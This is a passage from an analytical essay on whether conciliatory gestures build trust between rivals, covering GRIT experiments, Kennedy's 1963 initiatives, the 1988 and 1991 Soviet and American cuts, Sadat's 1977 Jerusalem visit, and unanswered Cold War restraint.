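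At first, women who had suffered equal retaliation responded to these promises with more cooperation than those who had lost 5 or 20 points. The difference soon faded, and Lindskold and colleagues presumed this was because the opponent never competed when the women exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated was not significantly less effective than one that had retaliated equally. The study is therefore some evidence for answering exploitation once conciliation has begun, but little evidence that a state must first prove it can hit back.

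Some laboratory versions of GRIT are firmer than Osgood's rules. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), a simulated player cooperated half the time at first. With some of the 96 subjects, it then announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. Good results from such a design would not show that Osgood's more patient policy works.

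*Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race* (Stone, 1996) reports the most awkward result in Kydd's terms. Its 40 subjects were classed beforehand as cooperators or competitors, according to what they generally value in dealings with others. Both groups responded cooperatively to GRIT, with no difference between them. That is good news for a government that only wants a response, but if competitive rivals reciprocate as readily as cooperative ones, a friendly response doesn't reveal which kind of rival it faces. With so few subjects, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

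All these subjects faced an opponent whose behavior the experimenters controlled, and they could lose only points or small rewards. Yoder and Haynes's players, who faced real partners, were much more reluctant to cooperate.

### Kennedy's initiatives of 1963

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy praised Soviet accomplishments and announced that the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did. On 15 June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers.

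On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later named these months "the Kennedy experiment".

Osgood considered this the only real trial of his strategy by a government. He thought each side answered most of the other's initiatives with steps of roughly equal importance, and that Americans and Russians came to think better of each other. The Russians called it "the policy of mutual example". Osgood was not a neutral judge, but the speed of Khrushchev's first response is some evidence for his view.

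The order of events weakens his case. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. The Soviet Union had also accepted the hotline in principle in April. So progress toward two of the thaw's main results had begun before the step that supposedly produced them. Horowitz, who counted both agreements as successes for unilateral pressure, wrote that the Soviet Union had been the first to urge a test ban.

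The first steps also required little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could continue testing underground. Khrushchev had long preferred missiles to bombers. Clinton St. Quarterly judged that neither side gave up anything that would limit its later options, and that many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than strategically. An expansionist government could have made the same gestures, so by Kydd's standard they were weak evidence of peaceful intent.

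Khrushchev had other reasons to want an agreement. The Cuban crisis had shown both leaders how easily a confrontation could escalate. His quarrel with China was becoming public that summer, which made calmer relations with the United States more valuable, and a test ban might make it harder for China or West Germany to acquire nuclear weapons. These motives explain his interest in a treaty better than its timing, since test-ban negotiations had begun in 1958. Kennedy's speech may have helped two governments reach an agreement that both already wanted, which is a smaller achievement than persuading a hostile government to change course.

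It's also doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood's plan. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that the president was familiar with Osgood's 1962 book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled that he had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s, and said Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. Bidgood found the book listed among Kennedy's papers, along with the name of a man in Michigan who had sent a copy. The listing shows that the book reached the White House, but not that Kennedy read it.

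By autumn the exchange was slowing. Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, gave several reasons. The administration thought Western hopes for further agreements were too high, West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives. The administration had to answer them or spoil the new mood, and it feared losing control of the process. The warnings that the Soviet Union would exploit American restraint had not come true.

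Bunn adds in a Belfer Center article that Etzioni overlooked later steps under President Lyndon Johnson. Over this longer period, the two sides made reciprocal cuts to their defence budgets, their troops in central Europe and their production of nuclear material for weapons.

Khrushchev responded within five days, so the episode never tested Osgood's most disputed rule, that a government should continue when its rival does nothing. The first steps also required little sacrifice, so the episode can't show how either government would have behaved if a response had required a real one.

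### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

Bidgood credits one other president, George H. W. Bush, with using GRIT. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced large cuts in American nuclear forces, without waiting for a treaty, and called on the Soviet Union to make similar ones. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had made unilateral cuts of his own in the late 1980s, answered on 5 October.

| Area | United States, 27 September | Soviet Union, 5 October |
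|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Destroy nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines |
| Short-range weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines | Remove them from surface ships and general-purpose submarines |
| Long-range bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert |
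| Long-range missiles | Take 450 off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| Nuclear tests | No change | Stop for one year |

Gorbachev answered Bush's speech in eight days and matched most of it category by category. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken the two countries nine years to negotiate. In January 1992, Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then the president of an independent Russia, announced further cuts.

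Much as Osgood had recommended, Bush acted first, in public, and invited a response without making his own cuts depend on it. But his first step was very large, which Osgood had advised against, and neither leader provided for inspections. Bush could take that risk because relations were already good. The Soviet Union had accepted German unification the year before, and the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance in eastern Europe, had dissolved in July. The initiatives are therefore better evidence that friendly governments can disarm quickly without a treaty than that GRIT can create trust between enemies.

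Both governments also had urgent reasons to withdraw these weapons whatever the other did. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet republics were breaking away with thousands of short-range warheads on their territory. Bush and Gorbachev both wanted those warheads back under central control while a central government still existed, and Gorbachev was also short of money. Many of the American weapons had lost their purpose. Short-range missiles in Germany could now hit little except Germany and countries that were no longer enemies.

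Gorbachev might have made some of the same cuts without Bush's speech, though probably not so quickly. The close match between the two lists suggests that the speech shaped his response. Bush did not match the Soviet halt to nuclear testing, but Congress imposed an American one the following year.

American officials later accused Russia of keeping some of the short-range weapons it had promised to eliminate, which Russia denied. Neither side had the right to inspect the other, so the United States could not prove its accusation and Russia could not easily disprove it.

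## Did the Soviet force cuts of 1988 convince the West?

On 7 December 1988, a month after George Bush's election as president, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million men within two years. He did not make the cuts conditional on Western action. Relations between Washington and Moscow were much less settled then than in 1991, when they were already good by the time Bush announced his nuclear cuts. The new American administration remained unconvinced for most of 1989, although much of the writing on costly signals treats Gorbachev's speech as a turning point.

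### What Gorbachev announced

Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, gave one troop figure for all Soviet forces and another for those in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In another passage, which the Los Angeles Times (1988) printed, he gave weapons totals that covered both Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union.

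| | Total cut | Part of the cut in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Artillery systems | 8,500 | No separate figure |
| Combat aircraft | 800 | No separate figure |

According to a Los Angeles Times commentary on the speech, *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika*, the cuts came to about 10 per cent of Soviet troops, 18 per cent of tanks, 27 per cent of artillery and 18 per cent of combat aircraft. The Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many troops as the United States.

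Gorbachev also said that six tank divisions would leave the three countries and disband by 1991, and that assault-landing and river-crossing units would leave with their equipment. The divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks and take on a structure he called "unambiguously defensive". A Soviet tank division had a little over 300 tanks, so the six divisions account for only about 2,000 of the 5,000. The other 3,000 or so had to come mostly from the divisions that stayed.

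### Why the tanks mattered more than the troops

NATO's main fear in Europe was that the Soviet forces already there would attack before American reinforcements could cross the Atlantic. That kind of attack needs tank divisions close to the border, assault troops to seize bridges, and bridging equipment for rivers where the defenders have blown up the bridges. A defending army wants some tanks for counterattacks, but it has much less use for equipment to cross rivers in another country.

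The headline cut of 500,000 men was weaker evidence than the withdrawal of forward tank divisions. An expansionist government could have cut many of those men from construction battalions and half-empty divisions far from Europe, and kept its ability to attack. It would have been much more reluctant to give up the forward tank divisions. *The Gorbachev Cuts*, an article in a socialist monthly, counted fifteen of these, so the six that Gorbachev was withdrawing made up two-fifths of the total.

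The choice of units may owe something to Western advice. The West German defence analyst Lutz Unterseher had spent years working out how to restructure armies so that they could defend but not easily invade. Unterseher (2018) recalls in *Pleasant Lunches* how such ideas reached Gorbachev's circle. He has an obvious stake in this account, but it would help explain why the list of units matched Western worries so well.

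Sceptics found gaps in the offer. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked whether the cuts would fall mainly in Czechoslovakia and Hungary or on the nineteen divisions in East Germany, which threatened NATO most. It also asked whether the Soviets would destroy the 5,000 tanks or move them further back. Either way, the Warsaw Pact would keep a large numerical advantage. William Waldegrave, a British minister, told Parliament that the Pact's lead in tanks and artillery would fall from about 3:1 to 2.5:1, though he welcomed the cuts as an important first step (Hansard, 1988).

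The cuts still left the Pact with a lead of 2.5:1, but they gave NATO more warning, because moving tanks from Russia to attack West Germany would take weeks of visible rail traffic. American intelligence objected in a September 1989 estimate that the cuts did not remove the Pact's ability to attack and would merely "extend the preparation time". But a longer preparation time is a large part of what a government afraid of surprise wants, since enough warning would let NATO prepare even if it had misjudged Soviet intentions.

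### What Western governments believed

The speech surprised American intelligence. In an estimate written two weeks earlier and later published by the National Security Archive (2018), analysts judged that the Soviets would prefer to cut forces in exchange for NATO cuts. They thought the Soviets might withdraw some troops from Hungary for political effect, and warned that they might present a reorganisation as a cut. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He said that if his office had predicted a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops a week before, "we would have been told we were crazy". His office had struggled to get others to consider predictions of cuts a tenth that size.

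If analysts thought the Soviet Union they knew would never make such cuts, seeing it do so should have changed their minds a good deal. Some people outside government did respond that way. Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called the troop cuts the most significant step since the alliance was founded. Western publics also seem to have relaxed sooner than their governments. On the day of the speech, Italy's defence minister complained to an American envoy that parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat", which made defence budgets hard to protect. He presumably had Gorbachev's earlier steps in mind, since the speech was still under way.

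Bush was more cautious. At a private meeting with Gorbachev and President Reagan that day, he said he would need a little time to review the issues. The review took months. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said in January 1989 that Gorbachev was conducting a peace offensive to make trouble within the Western alliance. In April an intelligence estimate recorded an open split among analysts. Some thought the new Soviet policies were mainly a tactic to gain breathing space before returning to the old rivalry. Others saw a lasting change in how the Soviet Union defined its interests. In May Bush said in a Texas speech that Moscow would have to earn a new relationship, because "promises are never enough".

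That was a fair description of the speech in December, before any forces had moved. By Kydd's standard, a promise to withdraw tanks is close to cheap talk until the tanks leave. The first tanks left Hungary in April, and in October American intelligence confirmed that the withdrawals were going as Gorbachev had said and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. It also reported that most of what the Soviets were doing made military sense anyway.

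Bowen's dissertation on how American officials read Soviet signals, *Getting Your Message Across* (2021), finds that Bush and Scowcroft understood the message and largely accepted that Gorbachev meant it. They doubted the rest of the Soviet leadership, because Gorbachev had angered his military and hardliners might remove him and reverse his policies.

Suppose an official was 80 per cent sure that Gorbachev wanted only security, but saw a 40 per cent chance that hardliners would replace him and return to the old policy. The chance of facing a security-seeking Soviet Union would then be 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, just below the 50 per cent a state needs before it holds back in Kydd's game. The worry was reasonable, and hardliners did attempt a coup in August 1991. The National Security Archive traces some of the military's anger back to these cuts. But the same worry could also have been a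 reason to reach agreements sooner, since a Soviet leader with Western agreements to show for his concessions might have been harder to remove. The Archive's historians think arms reductions could have come at least a year earlier without the delay.

### A costly signal or a GRIT strategy?

Kydd reads Gorbachev's concessions as a series of costly signals that grew until they were too large for an expansionist state to fake. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985 had persuaded few people in Washington. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, required the Soviet Union to destroy about 1,800 missiles and the United States about 850, and let each side inspect the other. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in May 1988. Western critics of the INF Treaty complained that it left the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops untouched and removed some of the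 missiles NATO relied on to offset it. The December cuts were aimed at that advantage, so they ruled out the possibility that the Soviet Union had agreed to the treaty only to make its conventional forces more useful.

In his 1998 article *GRIT, Gorbachev, and the End of the Cold War*, the political scientist Alan Collins sees Osgood's method in the same events. The cuts were public, unilateral and on a fixed timetable. Gorbachev also invited a response without specifying one. According to a news report from that week in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, he called the cuts "an invitation to work together", addressed to every country. Collins calculated that the cuts were 20 per cent larger than the most the West had demanded in its long negotiations over forces in central Europe.

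Gorbachev took a larger step because smaller ones had not worked, which is the opposite of what Osgood recommended. Under GRIT, a government that gets no response keeps its next step about the same size. In the summer of 1988, Soviet officials still thought of the cut of 500,000 troops as part of a mutual reduction. With negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons stalled, the Americans busy with an election, and several Soviet proposals going nowhere, Gorbachev decided in late October to make the cut alone. His decision fits Kydd's account better than Osgood's.

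Collins's reading fits the public's reaction better than it fits Bush's and Scowcroft's. The public's fear of the Soviet Union seems to have eased over several years of friendly gestures, much as Osgood would have expected, but Bush and Scowcroft feared that effect. In his memoirs Scowcroft wrote that the Soviets were masters at creating an atmosphere that weakened Western resolve, and that an early summit would only have helped them do it.

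### Can a step taken from weakness prove anything?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, explain the Soviet retreat mainly by economic decline. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. Gorbachev at first planned to raise military spending because he expected faster growth to pay for it, but the growth did not come. His foreign policy became radical only after the budget deficit had risen from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. Even many conservatives in the leadership agreed that the country had to reduce its commitments abroad.

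Brooks and Wohlforth explain why the Soviets acted and don't ask what the West should have concluded, but their account raises a problem for Kydd's. If a bankrupt expansionist state would have made the same cuts, the West couldn't tell from the cuts whether the Soviet Union was expansionist.

The earlier example of a hundred rivals, in which a neighbour's trust started at 40 per cent, shows how much damage this does. The first row below gives the original figures for scrapping tanks and bridging equipment. In the other two, all hundred states are short of money.

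| Who takes the step | Security-seeking (of 40) | Expansionist (of 60) | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage of money | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| Serious shortage | 38 | 36 | 51% |
| Shortage that leaves no choice | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Economic need makes a concession less informative, but the concession is worthless as a signal only if an expansionist government would have been just as likely to make it. That was probably not true in 1988. A Soviet government that needed money and still hoped to dominate Western Europe had better options. It could have cut forces at home and kept the forward tank divisions, or traded reductions with NATO, as American intelligence had expected. Gorbachev instead gave up river-crossing units in East Germany, which economic decline explains much less well than it explains his wish for a smaller army.

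That argument has limits. Talks with NATO could have taken years, and a government running out of money might not have been able to wait. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, had called for a smaller and better-equipped army the month before. Brooks and Wohlforth find that Soviet strategists hoped a retreat would loosen the Western alliance and leave the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers in a less divided world. Scowcroft's suspicion was therefore partly correct, although wanting NATO to weaken is very different from planning to attack it.

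Gorbachev also hid figures that would have helped the West judge how much he was giving up. On 3 November he told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, that the country spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did, and that publishing the figures would wreck his new foreign policy. After the speech he again refused to release them, because the cuts would have looked absurdly small beside the total. Accurate figures would also have made his need for savings more obvious, giving well-informed sceptics a second reason to be less impressed by the cuts.

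Soviet weakness also left it unclear how long the change would last. A state that gives up expansion because it can't afford it may want it again once it recovers, as the doubters in the April estimate warned. The cuts could not show whether the change would last, since a richer Soviet Union could rebuild six tank divisions.

### Letting Eastern Europe go

In a September 1989 directive, Bush asked for proof in the form of changes to Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could not reverse without great economic and political harm to itself. Within three months Gorbachev had allowed a larger change than Bush had asked for.

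In his speech, Gorbachev had promised that every country would be free to choose its own system, with no exceptions. Soviet leaders had made similar promises before, yet had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Events in 1989 tested the new promise. Poland got a non-communist prime minister in August. Hungary opened its border to the West in September, and thousands of East Germans left through it. In October a Soviet spokesman joked that Moscow now had a "Sinatra doctrine", which let its allies do things their own way. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and the several hundred thousand Soviet troops still in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

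For a state that hoped to dominate Europe, the Warsaw Pact countries of Eastern Europe were its most valuable asset, because an attack on the West would start from their territory and their armies made up much of the Pact's strength. Letting them go was also very hard to reverse, since regaining Poland would have required an invasion, not just the money needed to rebuild a tank division.

Bowen dates the change in Bush's own view to early December, almost exactly a year after the United Nations speech, when conversations with Gorbachev at Malta persuaded him that the Soviets were unlikely to use force to stop what was happening. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited each to 20,000 tanks in Europe, with inspections. This ended the Soviet numerical advantage, which the 1988 cuts had only reduced.

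Economic need also contributed to this retreat. Subsidies to Eastern Europe had become a heavy burden, and Brooks and Wohlforth point out that Leonid Brezhnev's government had privately ruled out invading Poland as early as 1980–81 because it lacked the means. But the reason for the retreat mattered less to Western security than the reason for the 1988 cuts had. Without bases and allies in central Europe, even a Soviet government that regretted the whole policy would have had great difficulty launching the attack NATO had feared for forty years.

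## What did Sadat's visit to Jerusalem prove?

Unlike Gorbachev, who withdrew forces that could have attacked the West, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt did not pull back his army when he flew to Jerusalem on 19 November 1977. Egypt and Israel had fought four wars since 1948 and were still formally at war, and no Arab head of state had made such a visit. Sixteen months later the two countries signed a peace treaty. The visit is the standard example of a leader trying to change a rival's mind with one dramatic gesture, though historians disagree about how much it changed.

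### The announcement and the invitation

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967. Sadat went to war in October 1973 to start getting it back, and American mediators then arranged two partial Israeli withdrawals. By 1977 President Jimmy Carter wanted a conference in Geneva to settle the whole Arab-Israeli conflict, but the governments could not agree on an agenda. *Sadat and His Legacy* (Alterman, 1998) collects accounts of what followed, including those by Hermann Eilts, the American ambassador in Cairo, and Eliahu Ben Elissar, an aide to Israel's new prime minister, Menachem Begin. Eilts remembered Sadat complaining that peace was slipping through his fingers "for procedural reasons".

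On 9 November, near the end of his *Speech to the Egyptian Parliament* (1977), Sadat put his text aside and said he was ready to go to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, applauded with everyone else. According to Ben Elissar, nobody in Israel believed him. Begin welcomed the idea and gave an oral invitation, but Sadat wanted one in writing, sent through Carter. Begin's staff started to think he would come only after he made that request. Eilts delivered the letter on 16 November, Sadat accepted the next day, and he landed in Israel on 19 November.

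The Israeli army suspected a trick. Its chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, told a newspaper on 15 November that Egypt was preparing for war in 1978 and that Sadat might be planning another deception like the one in 1973, when Egypt disguised its preparations for war as an exercise. The defence minister, Ezer Weizman, rebuked Gur for saying so in public.

### What Sadat conceded in the Knesset

In his address to the Israeli parliament, Sadat acknowledged that some people thought he was hiding plans for a new war (*Transcripts of Anwar el-Sadat and Menahem Begin Addresses to the Israeli Parliament*, 1977). He admitted that Arab governments had rejected Israel and that their diplomats would not even greet Israelis. He said Egypt now accepted living with Israel in permanent peace and would agree to any international guarantees Israel wanted.

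Sadat conceded no land. He demanded that Israel leave all the territory it had taken in 1967, including East Jerusalem, and accept a Palestinian state. He also said he had not come for a separate agreement between Egypt and Israel. Begin replied that everything was open to negotiation, and that Sadat already knew they disagreed about borders.

Even the recognition was incomplete. Kramer's *Barbara Walters, impresario of peace* quotes a report that Cairo told its ambassadors to treat the trip as an exception, not a signal for warmer contacts. When Moshe Dayan, the Israeli foreign minister, asked Sadat during the visit whether he had a peace treaty in mind, Sadat said no.

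### Would an Egypt planning war have paid these costs?

A hostile Egypt might have wanted to destroy Israel, or only to retake Sinai by force. Recognising Israel would have been awkward for a government that wanted to destroy it, since that government would later have to explain attacking a state it had publicly accepted. A government that wanted only Sinai could recognise Israel and still claim the right to attack Israeli troops on Egyptian land. So the recognition was better evidence that Egypt did not want to destroy Israel than that it would not fight for Sinai.

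The break with other Arab governments would have hurt either kind of war plan. In 1973 Syria had attacked at the same time as Egypt and forced Israel to divide its army. Sadat flew to Damascus three days before the visit and failed to win over President Hafez al-Assad. In December, Syria joined Libya, Algeria, South Yemen and the Palestine Liberation Organization in a front against Sadat's policy, and Egypt broke off relations with its Arab critics. If Egypt had meant to fight in 1978, it would have been giving up its second front. But its relations with Syria were already poor, so the visit worsened an existing quarrel.

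The resignations in Cairo are weaker evidence, because a president planning a ruse would have kept it from most of his ministers, and the same men might still have resigned. The foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, resigned in protest. Sadat named Fahmy's deputy, Muhammad Riad, to replace him, but Riad asked for time to think and then heard that he had resigned too. Sadat, an unelected leader, also had little to lose politically at home. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) finds that he worried little about public opinion, and the police broke up student protests against the trip.

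Sadat also risked his life. Some Egyptians whom Eilts met on the night of the departure were convinced that someone would assassinate him in Israel. The danger would have been the same if Sadat had been insincere, but he would then have had safer ways to put Israel off its guard. The visit also brought 2,500 foreign correspondents to Israel, whereas surprise attacks usually benefit from inattention.

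Sadat's visit did not weaken Egypt's own defences. The partners he gave up would have been more useful for attacking Israel than for guarding the Suez Canal. The visit is therefore an unusual answer to Montgomery's worry that a convincing concession leaves a peaceful state exposed. But Israel gained no extra warning time, because the Egyptian army was as strong after the visit as before it.

### A commitment that changes the rival's choice

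In 1987 the political scientists Zeev Maoz and Dan Felsenthal offered a different account, arguing that a government can sometimes do better by binding itself to cooperate whatever its rival does. According to *2 x 2 Games of Commitment in World Politics* (1989), only one side in each of their three games has a reason to bind itself, and both sides gain when it commits to a choice that would normally be worse for it whatever the rival did.

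The table below gives a simple example. Each cell ranks an outcome for Egypt and then for Israel, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Israel returns Sinai | Israel keeps Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt accepts Israel | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Egypt rejects Israel | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Egypt does better by rejecting Israel whether or not Israel returns Sinai. Israel expects that and keeps Sinai, so each side gets a payoff of 2. If Egypt first commits to accepting Israel, Israel prefers to return Sinai, and the payoffs rise to 3 for Egypt and 4 for Israel.

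The commitment, unlike a step in Kydd's model, works even if Israel already knows exactly what Egypt wants, because it changes what Egypt will do. Sadat's commitment was only partly binding because he could have withdrawn his recognition of Israel, though he could not have quickly repaired Egypt's alliances.

The result also depends on Israel wanting peace with Egypt more than it wants Sinai. If Israel's 3 and 4 in the top row were swapped, Israel would accept recognition and keep the land, which is Egypt's worst outcome. For a while Sadat feared this was happening. The historian Kenneth Stein writes in Alterman's collection that Sadat had expected Begin to announce a full withdrawal from Sinai right after the speech. When Begin came to Egypt on 25 December, he offered to give up most of Sinai but wanted to keep Israel's settlements and air bases there. By mid-January Sadat was talking about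 resigning.

### The psychological barrier

Sadat told the Knesset that suspicion and fear made up 70 per cent of the problem. In *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, Berenji (2020) uses declassified documents to argue that Sadat meant this and hoped a less frightened Israel would trade land for peace. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who was a visiting professor in Cairo that November and December, took up the idea in a 1985 article, *Overcoming the Psychological Barrier*.

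The psychological account helps explain some details of the trip. Israelis had heard for thirty years that their state had no right to exist. According to the Center for Israel Education's *Sadat Addresses the Knesset*, Sadat visited the Holocaust memorial and laid a wreath for Israel's fallen soldiers before he spoke. Those gestures addressed the fear of destruction more directly than another troop withdrawal would have. But Kelman has cautioned that a psychological approach should complement other explanations, not replace them.

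In polls that Goldfien cites, taken shortly before the Knesset voted on the Camp David agreements in September 1978, 75 per cent of Israelis supported the deal and 78 per cent supported the concessions to Egypt. The Knesset approved the agreements by 84 votes to 19. Israelis already had a signed agreement to judge when they were polled, so the polls cannot show how many of them the visit had persuaded. An earlier sign of a change in mood came in March 1978, when 348 reserve officers and soldiers wrote to Begin urging him to choose peace over settlements. At a meeting after the visit, Begin and other senior officials had also spoken of Sadat's sincerity.

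The Center for Israel Education (2025) is more sceptical about the role of psychology, arguing that American diplomacy worked by changing the physical arrangements in Sinai and keeping the two countries apart, and did not try to change their basic attitudes. Stein adds that Israelis still believed Egyptians doubted Israel's legitimacy. Both points are compatible with the evidence of the visit's effect if the change was a narrow one, in which Israelis came to believe that Egypt would not attack but did not come to like or trust Egyptians in general.

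### One large gesture or many small ones?

Sadat had made smaller overtures for years. In February 1971 he said he was willing to sign a peace agreement, and in 1972 he expelled thousands of Soviet advisers without asking Washington for anything in return. Indiana University Press' *Expanded Endnotes Chapter 1* notes that Henry Kissinger, then the American national security adviser, did not find Sadat's early gestures clear enough to be a serious offer. In *Gestures of Conciliation* (2000), which uses Sadat's overtures as its main case, the conflict researcher Christopher Mitchell argues that a gesture is more convincing when it is costly, hard to take back and hard to mistake for something else. The visit to Jerusalem met that standard much better than the earlier overtures had.

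Osgood had advised governments to start small. Berenji, in *Accepting Risks and Making Bold Gestures*, finds that leaders ignore such advice when they face a hawkish government, find the rivalry expensive and see negotiations deadlocked. Sadat faced all three conditions in 1977. Berenji's other cases include Gorbachev and the Indian prime minister Atal Behari Vajpayee, who rode a bus to Lahore in February 1999 to make peace with Pakistan. Pakistani troops were then moving into positions on the Indian side at Kargil, and by May the two countries were fighting. Berenji's conditions help explain why leaders make bold gestures, but they don't guarantee that the rival will reciprocate.

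Sadat's visit also followed some gradual progress. The agreements of 1974 and 1975 had separated the two armies, and the second put 200 Americans between them in Sinai. Israel had therefore seen Egypt keep two limited agreements before Sadat offered a much larger one, and the visit might not have worked without the first two.

### Had secret talks already settled it?

On 16 September 1977, two months before the visit, the Egyptian deputy prime minister Hassan Tuhami secretly met Dayan in Morocco. Many observers believe that Dayan promised him all of Sinai. If he did, the visit was largely a ceremony for a bargain already made in private. It would have confirmed Egyptian intentions that Israeli leaders already knew, and Sadat would have risked less than he seemed to. Goldfien finds that Sadat did not seem to believe peace was within reach until after this meeting.

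Ben Elissar, who was close to the talks, did not believe that Dayan made any such promise, but he had worked for Begin and had some reason to protect his reputation as a negotiator. Sadat's disappointment after the Knesset speech doesn't settle the matter either, since it might have come from having no promise or from thinking Israel had broken one. The later negotiations are better evidence. Begin fought for the Sinai settlements and air bases until September 1978, which would be odd if Israel had agreed a year earlier to give them up.

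The talks in Morocco also persuaded Israeli officials less than the objection assumes. Ben Elissar knew about them and still did not believe Sadat's announcement. Tuhami's assurances were close to cheap talk, because Egypt could have denied whatever a secret envoy said. Sadat's visit was watched on television around the world, so he could not deny it. The visit may well have confirmed what Begin and Dayan already suspected. But Israeli voters knew nothing of the talks, and Begin needed their support to give up land.

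The secret contacts made it less likely that Israel would humiliate Sadat, so this part of his risk was somewhat smaller than it appeared. But they did not reduce the harm from his break with Syria.

### Camp David and the price Sadat paid

Carter brought the two leaders to Camp David, his country retreat, in September 1978. *Explaining the Camp David Summit* describes how Sadat opened by demanding full withdrawal from Sinai, the West Bank and Gaza, and a five-year transition to Palestinian self-determination. He also privately gave Carter a handwritten document. Alterman says Sadat gave American presidents his fallback positions this way several times.

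Begin finally gave up all of Sinai, including the settlements and air bases. Sadat accepted a full peace treaty with diplomatic relations, which he had ruled out in Jerusalem, and settled for a vague plan for Palestinian autonomy. The treaty of March 1979 was in practice the separate peace he had told the Knesset he would not make. He stood by his acceptance of Israel, which had lost him his alliances, but gave up most of his demands for the Palestinians, which had required no sacrifice from him.

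The Arab League suspended Egypt and moved its headquarters from Cairo to Tunis, and most Arab governments cut diplomatic relations with Egypt. Jordan restored relations in 1984 and the League readmitted Egypt in 1989, both after Sadat's death. In September 1981 he jailed more than 1,500 of his opponents, and on 6 October Islamist soldiers from his own army killed him at a parade celebrating the 1973 war. They hated the treaty, the arrests and his refusal to govern by Islamic law, so the killing was only partly a consequence of the peace.

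Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty. In April 1982 Israel withdrew from the rest of Sinai, apart from a small disputed area at Taba, and the two countries have not fought a war since.

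## Why did some Cold War restraint go unanswered?

Israel gave up Sinai after Sadat's visit, Khrushchev answered Kennedy in 1963, and Gorbachev answered Bush in 1991. But at other times during the Cold War, one superpower held back and the other carried on much as before.

| Step | What the state gave up | What its rival did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts, 1955–60 | On paper, 3.3 million of 5.8 million men | Made no cuts in reply |
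| Halt in American missile numbers, 1967 | More launchers, but not more warheads | Built past the American total |
| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | An arsenal of doubtful military use | Signed a ban, then secretly expanded its own programme |
| Carter's decisions on the B-1 bomber (1977) and neutron weapon (1978) | Two new weapons, one with a cheaper substitute | Kept deploying new missiles |
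| Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests, 1985–87 | About eighteen months of testing | Kept testing |

A rival may fail to notice a step of restraint or explain it away. It may also be committed to its own programmes, or welcome the chance to get ahead. Most of these cases involve more than one of these reasons.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts

When Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet armed forces had about 5.4 million men. According to declassified documents that Bowen cites, his successors had reduced the authorised strength to 4.8 million by 1955. They didn't announce this cut, so no Western government could respond to it. Khrushchev then announced cuts of 640,000 men in August 1955, 1.2 million in May 1956, 300,000 in January 1958 and another 1.2 million in January 1960.

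The United States had far more nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's main advantage in Europe was its large army. In March 1956 Khrushchev told the Danish prime minister that the troop cuts would prove Soviet peacefulness and make NATO hard to justify to Western voters. Premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to President Eisenhower about the cuts three times that year. Eisenhower replied that the United States had begun such reductions after the Second World War, and he doubted that they would do much to remove fear.

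American officials could explain the 1956 Soviet troop cut without thinking better of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower thought the Soviets were copying his own "New Look" policy, which relied on nuclear weapons and fewer soldiers. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought Soviet farms and factories needed the men, and that Khrushchev also wanted to weaken the case for West German rearmament. Intelligence analysts expected the smaller army to fight better on a nuclear battlefield. Because the Soviet government published no detailed figures, officials could not tell how much of any cut was real.

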